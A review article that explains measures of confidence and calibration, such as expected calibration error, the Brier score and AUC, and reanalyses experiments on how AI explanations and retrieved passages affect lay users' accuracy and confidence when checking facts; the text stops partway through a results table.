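# Why people stay confident in wrong judgments when AI helps them check facts

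## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

People who want to know whether a claim is true often turn to a search engine, which finds passages of source text, or a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes answers in ordinary prose. Researchers have studied how accurate these tools make lay users, meaning people with no special training in fact-checking or in the subject of the claim, and how confident those users are in their conclusions. The tools tend to make lay users more accurate on average, but leave them confident in many of the judgments they get wrong.

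The opening example in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on fact-checking, is the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. A user who decides that the claim is true (it is) has made a verification judgment. If the user adds "I'm 80% sure", that figure is their stated confidence, which is how likely they think it is that their judgment is right.

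The user could have had several kinds of help. Retrieved passages are source text without a verdict. One passage for this claim describes a spacecraft's close approach to Neptune on 25 August 1989, and the user has to work out whether any other spacecraft went there. An explanation gives a verdict and reasons. ChatGPT judged the claim true, on the grounds that Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune and that the planet has 14 moons. A two-sided explanation sets an argument for the claim beside an argument against it. The argument against the Neptune claim rested on two mistakes, counting proposed future missions as visits and taking 14 moons to contradict "more than 13". A careful reader can catch both, but a hurried reader may notice only that two fluent paragraphs disagree.

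### Confidence, trust and reliance

Stated confidence is how sure users say they are of their own judgment. Trust is their attitude towards the AI system, and reliance is behaviour: whether they take the system's answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people follow a system when they should. People may also have to use a system they trust very little. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but went to the AI more readily, partly because they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person.

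Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Neither term describes how confident the user is afterwards. For example, a user might accept a wrong explanation but think it is only 50% likely to be right, which is overreliance with low confidence. Another might reject a correct explanation because of a half-remembered school lesson and be 95% sure about it, which is both under-reliance and a confident mistake.

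Papers that measure "confidence" differ in whose correctness they ask about. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants how likely it was that the language model's answer was right. For a true-or-false claim, confidence in the AI's answer converts easily into confidence in one's own. A user who gives the AI's verdict a 30% chance of being right and judges the opposite should have 70% confidence in their own judgment. With four answer options, as in part of that study, the conversion fails because rejecting one answer still leaves three. However, participants picked the model's answer in 82% of their multiple-choice responses, so both figures would mostly have concerned the same answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) uses "decision confidence" to mean users' belief that they can tell when it is appropriate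 to rely on a language model.

### Overconfidence and calibration error

The simplest measure compares two averages:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of judgments that are right

A user who averages 85% confidence and gets 70% of claims right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

Some studies ask for a single estimate at the end of the task. In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, lay participants evaluated 18 news headlines, then guessed how many they had got right and rated themselves against other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100. The guessed score gives a measure of overconfidence in roughly the sense above. The comparison with other Americans measures perceived rank, which people can misjudge while having a fair idea of their score. Neither answer shows which of the 18 judgments the person doubted, so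 a single estimate cannot give the average confidence on errors.

Calibration is a stricter standard than zero average overconfidence, because confidence has to match accuracy at each level. For example, about 80% of the judgments a person holds with 80% confidence should be right. A badly calibrated person can still have zero average overconfidence. Suppose a user is 90% confident in half of the claims and gets 70% of those right, then is 60% confident in the other half and gets 80% of those right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, but the user's confidence is off by 20 points at both levels.

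Expected calibration error catches this. The researcher sorts judgments into bands of confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band without regard to its sign, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in band m − accuracy in band m|

Here nₘ is the number of judgments in band m and N is the total. The user just described has an expected calibration error of 0.20. Because the formula uses absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, the result alone doesn't show whether a person is overconfident or underconfident.

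It also needs a lot of data. Each participant in the experiment by Si and colleagues judged 20 claims. Spread evenly over five bands, that is four judgments per band, so a single lucky guess would move a band's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues also had few judgments per person, so they computed the measure for whole groups. But individual errors can cancel out when judgments are pooled. If two people always say 75%, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, the pair looks perfectly calibrated although neither person is.

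Measured calibration can also depend on which band includes the boundary values. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, asked people for the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. Participants tended to give round numbers, which often fall on the boundary between two bands. The researchers ran the calculation twice, with boundary values first in the lower band and then in the upper one, and averaged the results.

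### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in judgment i, written as a fraction, and oᵢ is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right judgment at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, so confident errors are expensive. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

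The squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose a judgment has a true chance a of being right, and the person states confidence c. The expected score is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The last term does not depend on c, so the person gets the lowest expected score by honestly stating c = a. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. This property makes the Brier score suitable for paying participants. Hegeman and colleagues, for example, offered a $4 bonus, with a chance of winning equal to 1 minus the participant's Brier score in the final test.

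Nearly the same algebra takes apart the score of a whole set of judgments. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published this split in 1973. Group the judgments by stated confidence. Let wₖ be the share of judgments in group k, cₖ the confidence stated there, aₖ the share of them that are right, and ā the accuracy over all judgments. Then

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

or, in words, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

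The decomposition comes from averaging (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ) over the groups. The first part averages to the reliability term. The second part, what remains unpredictable within the groups, averages to ā(1 − ā) minus the variance of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy, ā.

The name "reliability" is misleading because a high value means poor calibration. It measures calibration error using squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, while expected calibration error uses absolute gaps. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the person is right, and it equals the score of someone who states their own overall accuracy every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats that score as the benchmark. Forecasts are useful only if they score lower, which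 requires resolution to be greater than reliability.

Brier scores are hard to compare between groups with different kinds of help because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy. The term is 0.24 for people who are right 60% of the time and 0.09 for people who are right 90% of the time. An AI that raises accuracy from 60% to 90% can therefore cut the Brier score by more than half even if users are no better at telling which of their judgments are wrong.

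### Discrimination

Discrimination is how far confidence is higher on right judgments than on wrong ones. Psychologists usually call it metacognitive sensitivity, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, review the ways to quantify it. One could just subtract average confidence on errors from average confidence on right judgments. The more common statistic is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right judgment and one wrong judgment at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence:

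AUC = (pairs in which the right judgment has higher confidence + half of the ties) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong judgment)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right judgment was made with more confidence than every wrong one. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the language model GPT-3.5's value of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions as "modest separation".

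The AUC uses only the order of the confidence ratings, so a general habit of giving high or low ratings does not change it. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts this as a key advantage over a plain correlation between accuracy and confidence, but it also means that the AUC cannot detect miscalibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of a participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though the participant is massively overconfident.

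Resolution, the middle term of the Brier split, is related to discrimination but can't replace it, because it measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, regardless of whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that forecasts that are exactly wrong every time reach the maximum resolution. Similarly, a person whose doubts fall mainly on the judgments they got right has substantial resolution but an AUC below 0.5.

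Discrimination is also hard to compare between a group with AI help and a group without it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* lists task performance among the nuisance variables that should not affect a measure of metacognitive ability. AI help changes task performance, so a difference in measured discrimination may partly reflect the groups' difference in accuracy.

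### Two users with the same accuracy

Two invented users show that people can score the same on one of these measures and differently on another. User A knows nothing about the subject and always follows an advisor that is right 78% of the time, the accuracy Si and colleagues measured for their ChatGPT explanations. A knows the advisor's record and reports 78% confidence on every claim. User B is also right on 78 of 100 claims, but has some sense of which answers are more likely to be right. B reports 90% confidence on 70 claims and gets 63 right, and reports 50% on the other 30 and gets 15 right.

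Both users are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches their accuracy at every level they use, and both average 78%. User A states 78% confidence on all 100 judgments, including the 22 errors. User B states 90% on 70 judgments, 7 of them wrong, and 50% on the other 30, 15 of them wrong. B's confidence therefore averages about 82% on right judgments and 63% on wrong ones, while A's is 78% on both. A's reliability and resolution are both zero, so A's Brier score is the uncertainty term alone, 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. B's resolution is 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.78)² + 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.78)², or about 0.034, which lowers B's score to 0.138.

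A's resolution is zero when the question is whether A's judgments are right, but some papers apply the split to a different question. Hegeman and colleagues, for example, asked for the probability that a cell was cancerous. Asked the equivalent question about claims, A would say "78% likely to be true" of some and "22% likely to be true" of others. If half of the claims are true and the advisor errs equally often on true and false claims, A's resolution is about 0.078, because following the advisor sorts true claims from false ones. The uncertainty term becomes 0.25, and the total is again 0.172. So a paper can report good resolution for people who cannot tell which of their own judgments are wrong.

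If A instead has an advisor that is right 95% of the time, and A reports 95% confidence in each claim, A is still perfectly calibrated. The Brier score drops to about 0.048, and A makes only 5 errors per 100 claims instead of 22. A is better off, even though A's confidence on errors has risen by 17 points, from 78% to 95%.

This follows from a general relation. For anyone who is perfectly calibrated,

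average confidence on errors = ā − resolution / (1 − ā)

where ā is again overall accuracy. With no resolution, confidence on errors simply equals accuracy. Hegeman and colleagues make a related observation about machines: a highly accurate AI that is well calibrated has to be very certain most of the time. The image classifier in their study was about 94% accurate, and once they had calibrated it, it gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% on more than 80% of the pictures. A calibrated person who does nothing but follow such a system is in the same position, mistakes included.

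User C follows the original advisor, which is 78% accurate, but reports 95% confidence in every answer. User D also gets 78 claims right and, like the extreme participant above, reports 100% confidence in those answers and 99% in the 22 wrong ones.

| User | Right out of 100 | Stated confidence | Confidence on errors | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 78% always | 78% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.172 |
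| B | 78 | 90% on 70 claims, 50% on 30 | 63% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.138 |
| A with the better advisor | 95 | 95% always | 95% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| C | 78 | 95% always | 95% | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.201 |
| D | 78 | 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 99% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.216 |

High confidence on errors can thus come from poor discrimination (A), poor calibration (D) or both (C). Confidence on errors doesn't distinguish these cases by itself. C is overconfident by 17 points and the better-advised A isn't overconfident, yet both are 95% confident in their errors. A study that reports confidence on wrong judgments must also report confidence on right judgments and overall accuracy to show what went wrong.

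The remedy depends on which case applies. C should say a lower number. If C learns to say 78% (whether training can teach people this is a separate question), C becomes A, and confidence on errors falls from 95% to 78%. Lowering every answer further would understate C's accuracy. If A goes on to say 65% everywhere, confidence on errors drops to 65%, but so does confidence on the 78 right judgments, and the Brier score worsens from 0.172 to about 0.189. An intervention that lowers confidence on every judgment can therefore seem to work when only confidence on errors is measured, yet leave a calibrated user worse off.

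A has no way to tell which claims the advisor is likely to have got wrong. Clues such as a contradiction inside the explanation, or a source that doesn't support it, could help A move towards B. D already has the information and only mislabels it. If D treated "99%" as a signal to switch the answer, D would get every claim right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a parallel in AI systems. Engineers can often fix a model's calibration after training by rescaling its confidence scores, but improving its discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Hegeman and colleagues make much the same distinction for people, between a uniform shift in how certain someone sounds and a new ability to adjust certainty to each case.

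### Why a rating from 1 to 5 is not a probability

All the formulas above except the AUC assume that people state their confidence as a probability. Many experiments ask for a rating instead. Si and colleagues had users rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and converted the ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The converted ratings may not be directly comparable with accuracy, even though they look like probabilities, because users did not state them as probabilities.

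The converted confidence ratings aren't probabilities, as the bottom of the scale shows. A pure guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so a user who chooses 1 because they have no idea should count as 50% confident. The conversion gives them 0. As a probability, 0 would mean the user was certain of being wrong, and anyone certain of that would give the other answer. A user who guessed on every claim and chose 1 each time would appear underconfident by 50 points. Their Brier score would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 if they had stated 50%.

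Another way to convert the ratings is to let 1 stand for 50% and 5 for 100%, so that 2, 3 and 4 become 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%. A converted score s then becomes 0.5 + s/2. Si and colleagues report average confidence above 0.6 on wrong judgments, which corresponds to an average rating above 3.4 and, under this conversion, to more than 80%. The 80% figure is closer to what users meant if they took 1 to mean a guess and spaced the other ratings evenly, but it is hard to know whether they did. Some may have taken the midpoint, 3, to mean fifty-fifty. In that case the original conversion is about right in the middle of the scale, but its values below 50% have no sensible interpretation.

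People also differ in how they use such scales. According to *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, psychologists noticed long ago that some observers are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are, and calling either group overconfident or underconfident assumes that their ratings report a probability of being correct. That is a large assumption for a 1–5 scale. The conversion a researcher chooses strongly affects the size of any overconfidence computed from such ratings, and sometimes determines whether a user appears overconfident or underconfident. For example, if a user is right 70% of the time and their rescaled ratings average 0.6, the first conversion treats that average as 60%, which makes them underconfident by 10 points, and the second treats it as 80%, which makes them overconfident by 10.

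The small number of steps seems to be a lesser problem. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy in recognition memory* compared scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. When participants who recognised an item chose the top of the scale, they were right 97%, 94%, 98% and 98% of the time respectively. Remembering studied items differs from fact-checking, so the result applies only loosely, but it suggests that a coarse rating can still put judgments in a meaningful order, which is all the AUC requires. Users who rate their errors as highly as their correct judgments on a 1–5 scale discriminate poorly, whatever probabilities they had in mind.

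## The experiment that compared no evidence, passages, explanations and both

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to judge 20 claims. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation or both. People with explanations were about as accurate as people with passages and took less than half the time, but they usually accepted the explanation even when it was wrong. People with passages were more confident in their judgments than people with explanations, whether they were right or wrong.

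### How the experiment worked

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia pages to fool other people. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. Si and colleagues randomly drew 200 claims, half of them true, that each take at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. These are probably harder than most of what people look up, since someone wrote each one to mislead.

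Each participant judged ten true and ten false claims in random order, rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5, and wrote down how they had decided. They had no time limit, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. The researchers rejected the responses of anyone who failed both attention checks. Participants earned at least $14 an hour. In the version posted in 2023, Si and colleagues also mention bonuses for people who performed particularly well or left insightful comments, but they describe no reward for accurate confidence ratings.

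Sixteen people took part in each of five conditions:

- no evidence, only the claim
- ten passages from Wikipedia
- a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict
- a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT argued both for and against the claim
- the ten passages together with the one-sided explanation

The passages averaged 188 words, so a participant who opened and read all ten read nearly 1,900 words per claim. The page showed only the most relevant passage in full, and participants clicked to open the others. The ten passages contained every sentence needed to check the claim for 81.5% of the claims, and at least one of those sentences for 93%.

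The researchers produced the explanations by giving ChatGPT the claim and the same ten passages, and asking for a short paragraph on whether the claim was true. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Without the passages, it was right for only 59.5%, about the same as participants who had no evidence. The 78% measures only the verdicts, so some explanations may have given bad reasons for a correct verdict. When participants saw both the passages and the explanation, the explanation cited the passages it drew on.

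Si and colleagues report 1,500 judgments in total, but 80 people judged 20 claims each, which makes 1,600. The 1,500 looks like a slip, because their statistics fit 16 people per condition.

### Accuracy and time

The table leaves out the two-sided explanation, whose effect on accuracy is a subject of its own.

| Help | Accuracy | Minutes per claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
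|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 59% | not stated in the text | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 2.53 | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 2.7 | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns divide the claims by whether the one-sided explanation gave the right verdict. This division is the same for every condition, even where people never saw that explanation, so the conditions can be compared on the same kind of claim. The 77% is an average of those two columns, weighted 78 to 22. It is approximate, because the same calculation gives 76% for explanations alone, where the reported figure is 74%.

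Both passages (p = 0.0018) and explanations (p = 0.00015) made people significantly more accurate than no evidence. The one-point difference between passages and explanations was not significant (p = 0.32), but the difference in time was (p = 0.000009). Si and colleagues mention a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, but the p-values they print match uncorrected one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The three significant results stay below 0.05 even after doubling each p-value to make the test two-sided and multiplying it by nine, the number of hypotheses in the 2023 version, to correct for multiple tests.

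The results for claims that ChatGPT got wrong are less certain. Each participant saw only four or five such claims on average, so individual scores varied widely. The explanation group averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. In a chart caption, Si and colleagues call this significantly lower than the 49% average for people without evidence, but they report no test. Their published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.10 (two-sided) or just under 0.05 (one-sided). There is decent evidence that people with a wrong explanation did worse than they would have with passages, since that 19-point gap has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The evidence that they did worse than they would have with no evidence is weaker.

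Adding passages to the explanation made little detectable difference. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 8 percentage points more often than people who saw only the explanation, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.15). When ChatGPT was right, people who saw both were right 8 points more often than people who saw only passages, but this was also not significant (p = 0.07). Si and colleagues write in their introduction that two-sided explanations and the combination of passages and an explanation both "significantly reduce over-reliance", but their tests support this only for two-sided explanations.

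Their conclusion that combining passages and explanations has no benefit over either alone is also too strong. With 16 people per condition and this much variation between people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in overall accuracy only if the difference was at least about 12 points. The combination may well be a few points better than either kind of help alone. It is certainly slower than an explanation alone, since people with both took as long as people with only passages.

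Across all participants, average time was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.10). Si and colleagues describe the correlations within each condition as weak too, but the one in the explanation condition was −0.54, which is not weak. Slower participants in that condition tended to be less accurate. This may be chance, as it is one of five correlations and is based on 16 people. Alternatively, slower participants may have overruled ChatGPT more often, which was usually a mistake.

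A participant who accepted every explanation would have been right 78% of the time, but participants who saw explanations were right only 74% of the time. Out of 100 claims, they rejected about 10 of ChatGPT's 78 right verdicts and 8 of its 22 wrong ones, so they were right only about 43% of the time when they overruled it. They rejected 35% of the wrong verdicts and only 13% of the right ones, so they weren't accepting verdicts blindly. But ChatGPT was right so much more often than wrong that they still rejected more right verdicts than wrong ones, which lowered their accuracy.

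### Where the errors came from

The same figures give a rough count of how many errors people made on claims that ChatGPT got right and on claims that it got wrong. Out of 100 claims,

errors = 78 × (1 − accuracy where ChatGPT was right) + 22 × (1 − accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong)

| Help | Errors per 100 claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Share where ChatGPT was wrong |
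|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 41.6 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 27% |
| Passages | 26.5 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 38% |
| Explanation | 24.4 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 59% |
| Passages and explanation | 22.7 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 55% |

Explanations removed about 20 errors per 100 claims where ChatGPT was right and added about 3 where it was wrong. Passages removed about 14 where it was right and added none where it was wrong. The net reductions were similar, so overall accuracy was nearly the same with explanations as with passages.

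Wrong explanations did not cause all 14 of the errors people made on those claims. People without any evidence got 11 of the same 22 claims wrong, since they were more or less guessing. The 65% acceptance rate for ChatGPT's wrong explanations therefore overstates how many people would have judged correctly without them.

The 38% for passages needs a different explanation, because these participants had no verdict to follow. ChatGPT worked from the same ten passages and was wrong more often when they lacked some of the evidence, so the claims it got wrong were often hard for people reading those passages too.

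These shares are uncertain because the accuracy figures behind them are uncertain. If accuracy on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong varies across its 95% interval and the other figures stay fixed, the share ranges from about 54% to 62% with explanations and from about 30% to 45% with passages. The two ranges don't overlap, so the share remains higher with explanations.

When people saw explanations, about three in five of their errors came from accepting a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, and the rest came from rejecting a right one. A method that only made people more suspicious of ChatGPT wouldn't reduce the wrongful rejections, and would probably add to them.

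### Confidence on right and wrong judgments

Si and colleagues averaged the converted confidence ratings, which run from 0 to 1, separately for right and wrong judgments. Without evidence, confidence was low on both. With help, it was generally above 0.6 on right judgments and also above 0.6 on wrong ones. On both, people who had only explanations, whether one-sided or two-sided, were less confident than people who had passages, with or without an explanation.

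Both the 2023 version of the paper and the final one show the averages for each condition only in a bar chart, without giving the values in the text. Readers therefore can't tell from the text how much less confident people were with explanations, or how much more confident they were in right judgments than in wrong ones.

People who saw only explanations relied most on ChatGPT's wrong advice. They had the lowest accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong, 35%, compared with 54% for people who saw passages, yet they were less confident in their errors. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in the two groups, so passages apparently made people more confident than explanations did without making them more accurate overall.

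People with explanations were also less confident in their right judgments, which looks more like general caution than a better ability to spot their errors.

People who accepted wrong explanations may also have been very confident, which the average over all errors would not show. Si and colleagues did not report confidence separately for errors that came from accepting a wrong verdict and errors that came from rejecting a right one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people with explanations averaged 0.70 when they accepted a wrong verdict and 0.50 when they rejected a right one. With the shares worked out above, their average confidence on errors would be about 0.62. If people with passages averaged 0.65 on their errors, they would look more confident, even though the people ChatGPT had misled averaged 0.70. Nothing in the published results rules these numbers out.

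Confidence on errors also has to be considered alongside the number of errors. People without evidence made about 42 errors per 100 claims and were unsure of most of their judgments. People with any of the three kinds of help in the table made 23 to 27 and were much surer of their errors. Some of that rise in confidence would occur even in well-calibrated people, as it did for user A with the better advisor.

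### Whether the participants were overconfident

Si and colleagues call their participants "over-confident" on wrong judgments. Their stated goal is for users to be confident when right and unconfident when wrong, so their criticism is about discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. Overconfidence in the usual sense, where confidence exceeds accuracy, is harder to establish from what they report.

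Whether people were overconfident on average depends on how their ratings are converted to percentages. If a rating of 0.6 means 60%, their average confidence was just above 60%, lower than the 73% or 74% of judgments they got right, so they were underconfident. If 0.6 means 80%, average confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 6 points with explanations and 7 with passages, but only by about 3 with both. The second reading is more plausible for a true-or-false task, though Si and colleagues do not report telling participants what the numbers meant.

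On that second reading, people with explanations could have set their confidence better by considering whether they agreed with ChatGPT. They were right about 83% of the time when they accepted its verdict and less than half the time when they rejected it. A person who stated 83% confidence after every acceptance and 50% after every rejection would average about 69% when wrong and 79% when right. The participants averaged more than 80% when wrong. They were arguably overconfident, but that depends on an assumption about what they meant by a 3 or a 4.

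The small groups are a separate problem. Participants with passages or explanations made about five errors each, so the average confidence on errors in each condition comes from about 85 ratings by 16 people. Those people may use the scale very differently. If one of them answers 5 throughout where another person would have answered 3, the group's average rises by 0.03. If average confidence varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a guess but not an extreme one, a difference between two conditions would need to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant. Since different people took part in each condition, a smaller difference could mean that the passage group happened to include more people who tend to give high ratings.

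Si and colleagues report no significance tests on confidence, and the nine hypotheses in their 2023 version are all about accuracy and time. The confidence results come from a short analysis near the end of the paper and are best treated as a lead for other experiments. Confidence on errors was high with every kind of help and low without help, so that finding is more believable than the ranking of passages above explanations, which needs confirmation.

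### Tests with newer models

The explanations came from the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Si and colleagues generated them in July and August of that year and warned that newer versions might change some results. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated their design with a current model.

A better model would change the sources of error even if people behaved as before. Suppose explanations were right 95% of the time, and people still accepted 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones. They would make about 16 errors per 100 claims instead of 24. Only about a fifth of those 16 would come from accepting wrong verdicts, and the rest would come from rejecting right ones. People might also learn to accept more of a better model's verdicts, which would reduce these unnecessary rejections but make people more likely to accept the model's remaining mistakes.

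The most similar larger experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, and asked Prolific workers to judge sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. They compared ten conditions with about 72 people in each, and analysed 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was only about 60% accurate.

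On these sentences, people who saw search results and quotations did better than unassisted people when the fact-checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. These results match the pattern Si and colleagues found, but they come from more than four times as many people per condition and include a test of the comparison with unassisted people, which Si and colleagues' results lack.

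In a later round, when the workers had more practice, Jain and colleagues found that evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Practised workers had more accuracy to lose from bad advice than the 2023 participants, who were close to guessing. The main results concern accuracy and reliance, so they don't show whether evidence makes people more confident than a verdict does.

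In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked about confidence in almost the same way as Si and colleagues. They showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 5. One group had the full article, another had three passages from it, and another had an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI.

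People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 64.7% for people with passages and 71.5% for people with the full article. These rates and the reported accuracy imply that people with explanations caught about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 80% for people with passages. Yet average confidence was 4.2 with explanations, 4.2 with passages and 4.1 with the full article, and the differences were not significant. The difference in overreliance was probably larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer whether or not it was right.

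Irons and colleagues had 54 people per group and still found no sign that passages make people more confident than explanations do, which is some evidence against the 2023 ranking. But they averaged confidence over all judgments, so they could have missed a difference confined to errors. In both experiments, how often people fell for wrong AI answers was a poor guide to how confident they were. In 2023, the people who fell for them most often were less confident than people with passages, and in 2026 they were equally confident.

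Other recent studies differ on whether explanations increase overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in the 2023 experiment, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. Participants in that study could consult the evidence, and often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. In the 2023 experiment, people given only explanations had no evidence to consult, and people given both explanations and passages still accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts.

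## How retrieved passages and sources affect confidence

A retrieved passage comes without a verdict, so readers have to find the relevant sentence, interpret it, and decide whether it settles the claim. They can make a mistake at any of these steps and still become more confident, because they have read something on the subject. Even so, passages help people catch an AI's mistakes. It is less clear whether readers become less confident when a passage is incomplete or unreliable.

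### Finding the sentence, reading it and deciding

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants given passages had nearly 1,900 words to read per claim and spent about two and a half minutes on it. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, they could read about 600 words in that time, or three passages. Most must have skimmed or left passages unopened. The page highlighted the claim's keywords in the text, which made skimming easier, and one participant described reaching a judgment by summarising the highlighted parts.

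Highlighting works when the claim and the source use the same words, but the people who wrote these claims were trying to fool readers. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts" and then went to New York "to be submerged in soil". Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave is in the Bronx. Highlighting the claim's words would mark "New York" but not "died" or "interred". Hughes was also governor of New York, so a reader could find many highlighted mentions of the state without learning where he was buried.

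A reader who finds the right sentence can still misread it. Si and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for wrong judgments when they had both passages and a correct explanation. In 38.1% of these judgments, people had misinterpreted the evidence, and in 28.6% the evidence was insufficient and they guessed. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 32 wrong judgments.

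One of these participants was judging the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. They missed most of the relevant text, writing that the passages were mostly about songs and that they had found a couple of tours but nothing about eleven. They still judged the claim true. ChatGPT's explanation on the same page listed nine tours and concluded that the evidence did not support eleven.

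Readers also have to decide how far to trust a passage. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, together with evidence documents with the sources deliberately left out. Participants tried to guess the sources from the documents' format, language and, most often, use of statistics. Some found a document more credible because it contained numbers, although including numbers doesn't make a document reliable.

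Si and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence only once per claim, after judging it, so we can't tell from the ratings at which step confidence rose. But a retrieved paragraph about the right band or politician can feel like progress even if it lacks the fact needed to judge the claim.

### When part of the evidence is missing

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages lacked at least one necessary sentence for 37 of the 200 claims, and had none of the evidence for 14 of those 37. ChatGPT was right on 67.6% of the 37 claims and 80.4% of the other 163.

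People with any kind of help were also less accurate when evidence was missing, and the drop was large for those who had passages, with or without an explanation. People who saw only the claim showed no such drop, which suggests that the missing evidence lowered accuracy, not that these claims were harder.

Si and colleagues do not report whether confidence fell too, so it is unclear whether readers noticed that something was missing or the passages made them feel informed when they were not.

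Missing evidence probably explains only a minority of the errors. People who saw retrieved passages misjudged about 27 of every 100 claims. The evidence was incomplete for 18 to 19 of those 100, and guessing on those would produce about 9 errors. The other 18 or so errors were on claims with all the necessary evidence on the page or a click away.

Irons and colleagues compared how readers fare with a full article and with only three paragraphs from it. They used three news articles about threatened animals, written for the general public, and five AI answers about each, on points such as where the reported study took place and what it found.

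Software chose the three paragraphs whose wording was closest to the AI's answer, which can be a problem when the answer is wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%, but the AI's answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. A reader whose three paragraphs don't include the real figures has little to check the AI's numbers against.

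| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 4.1 |
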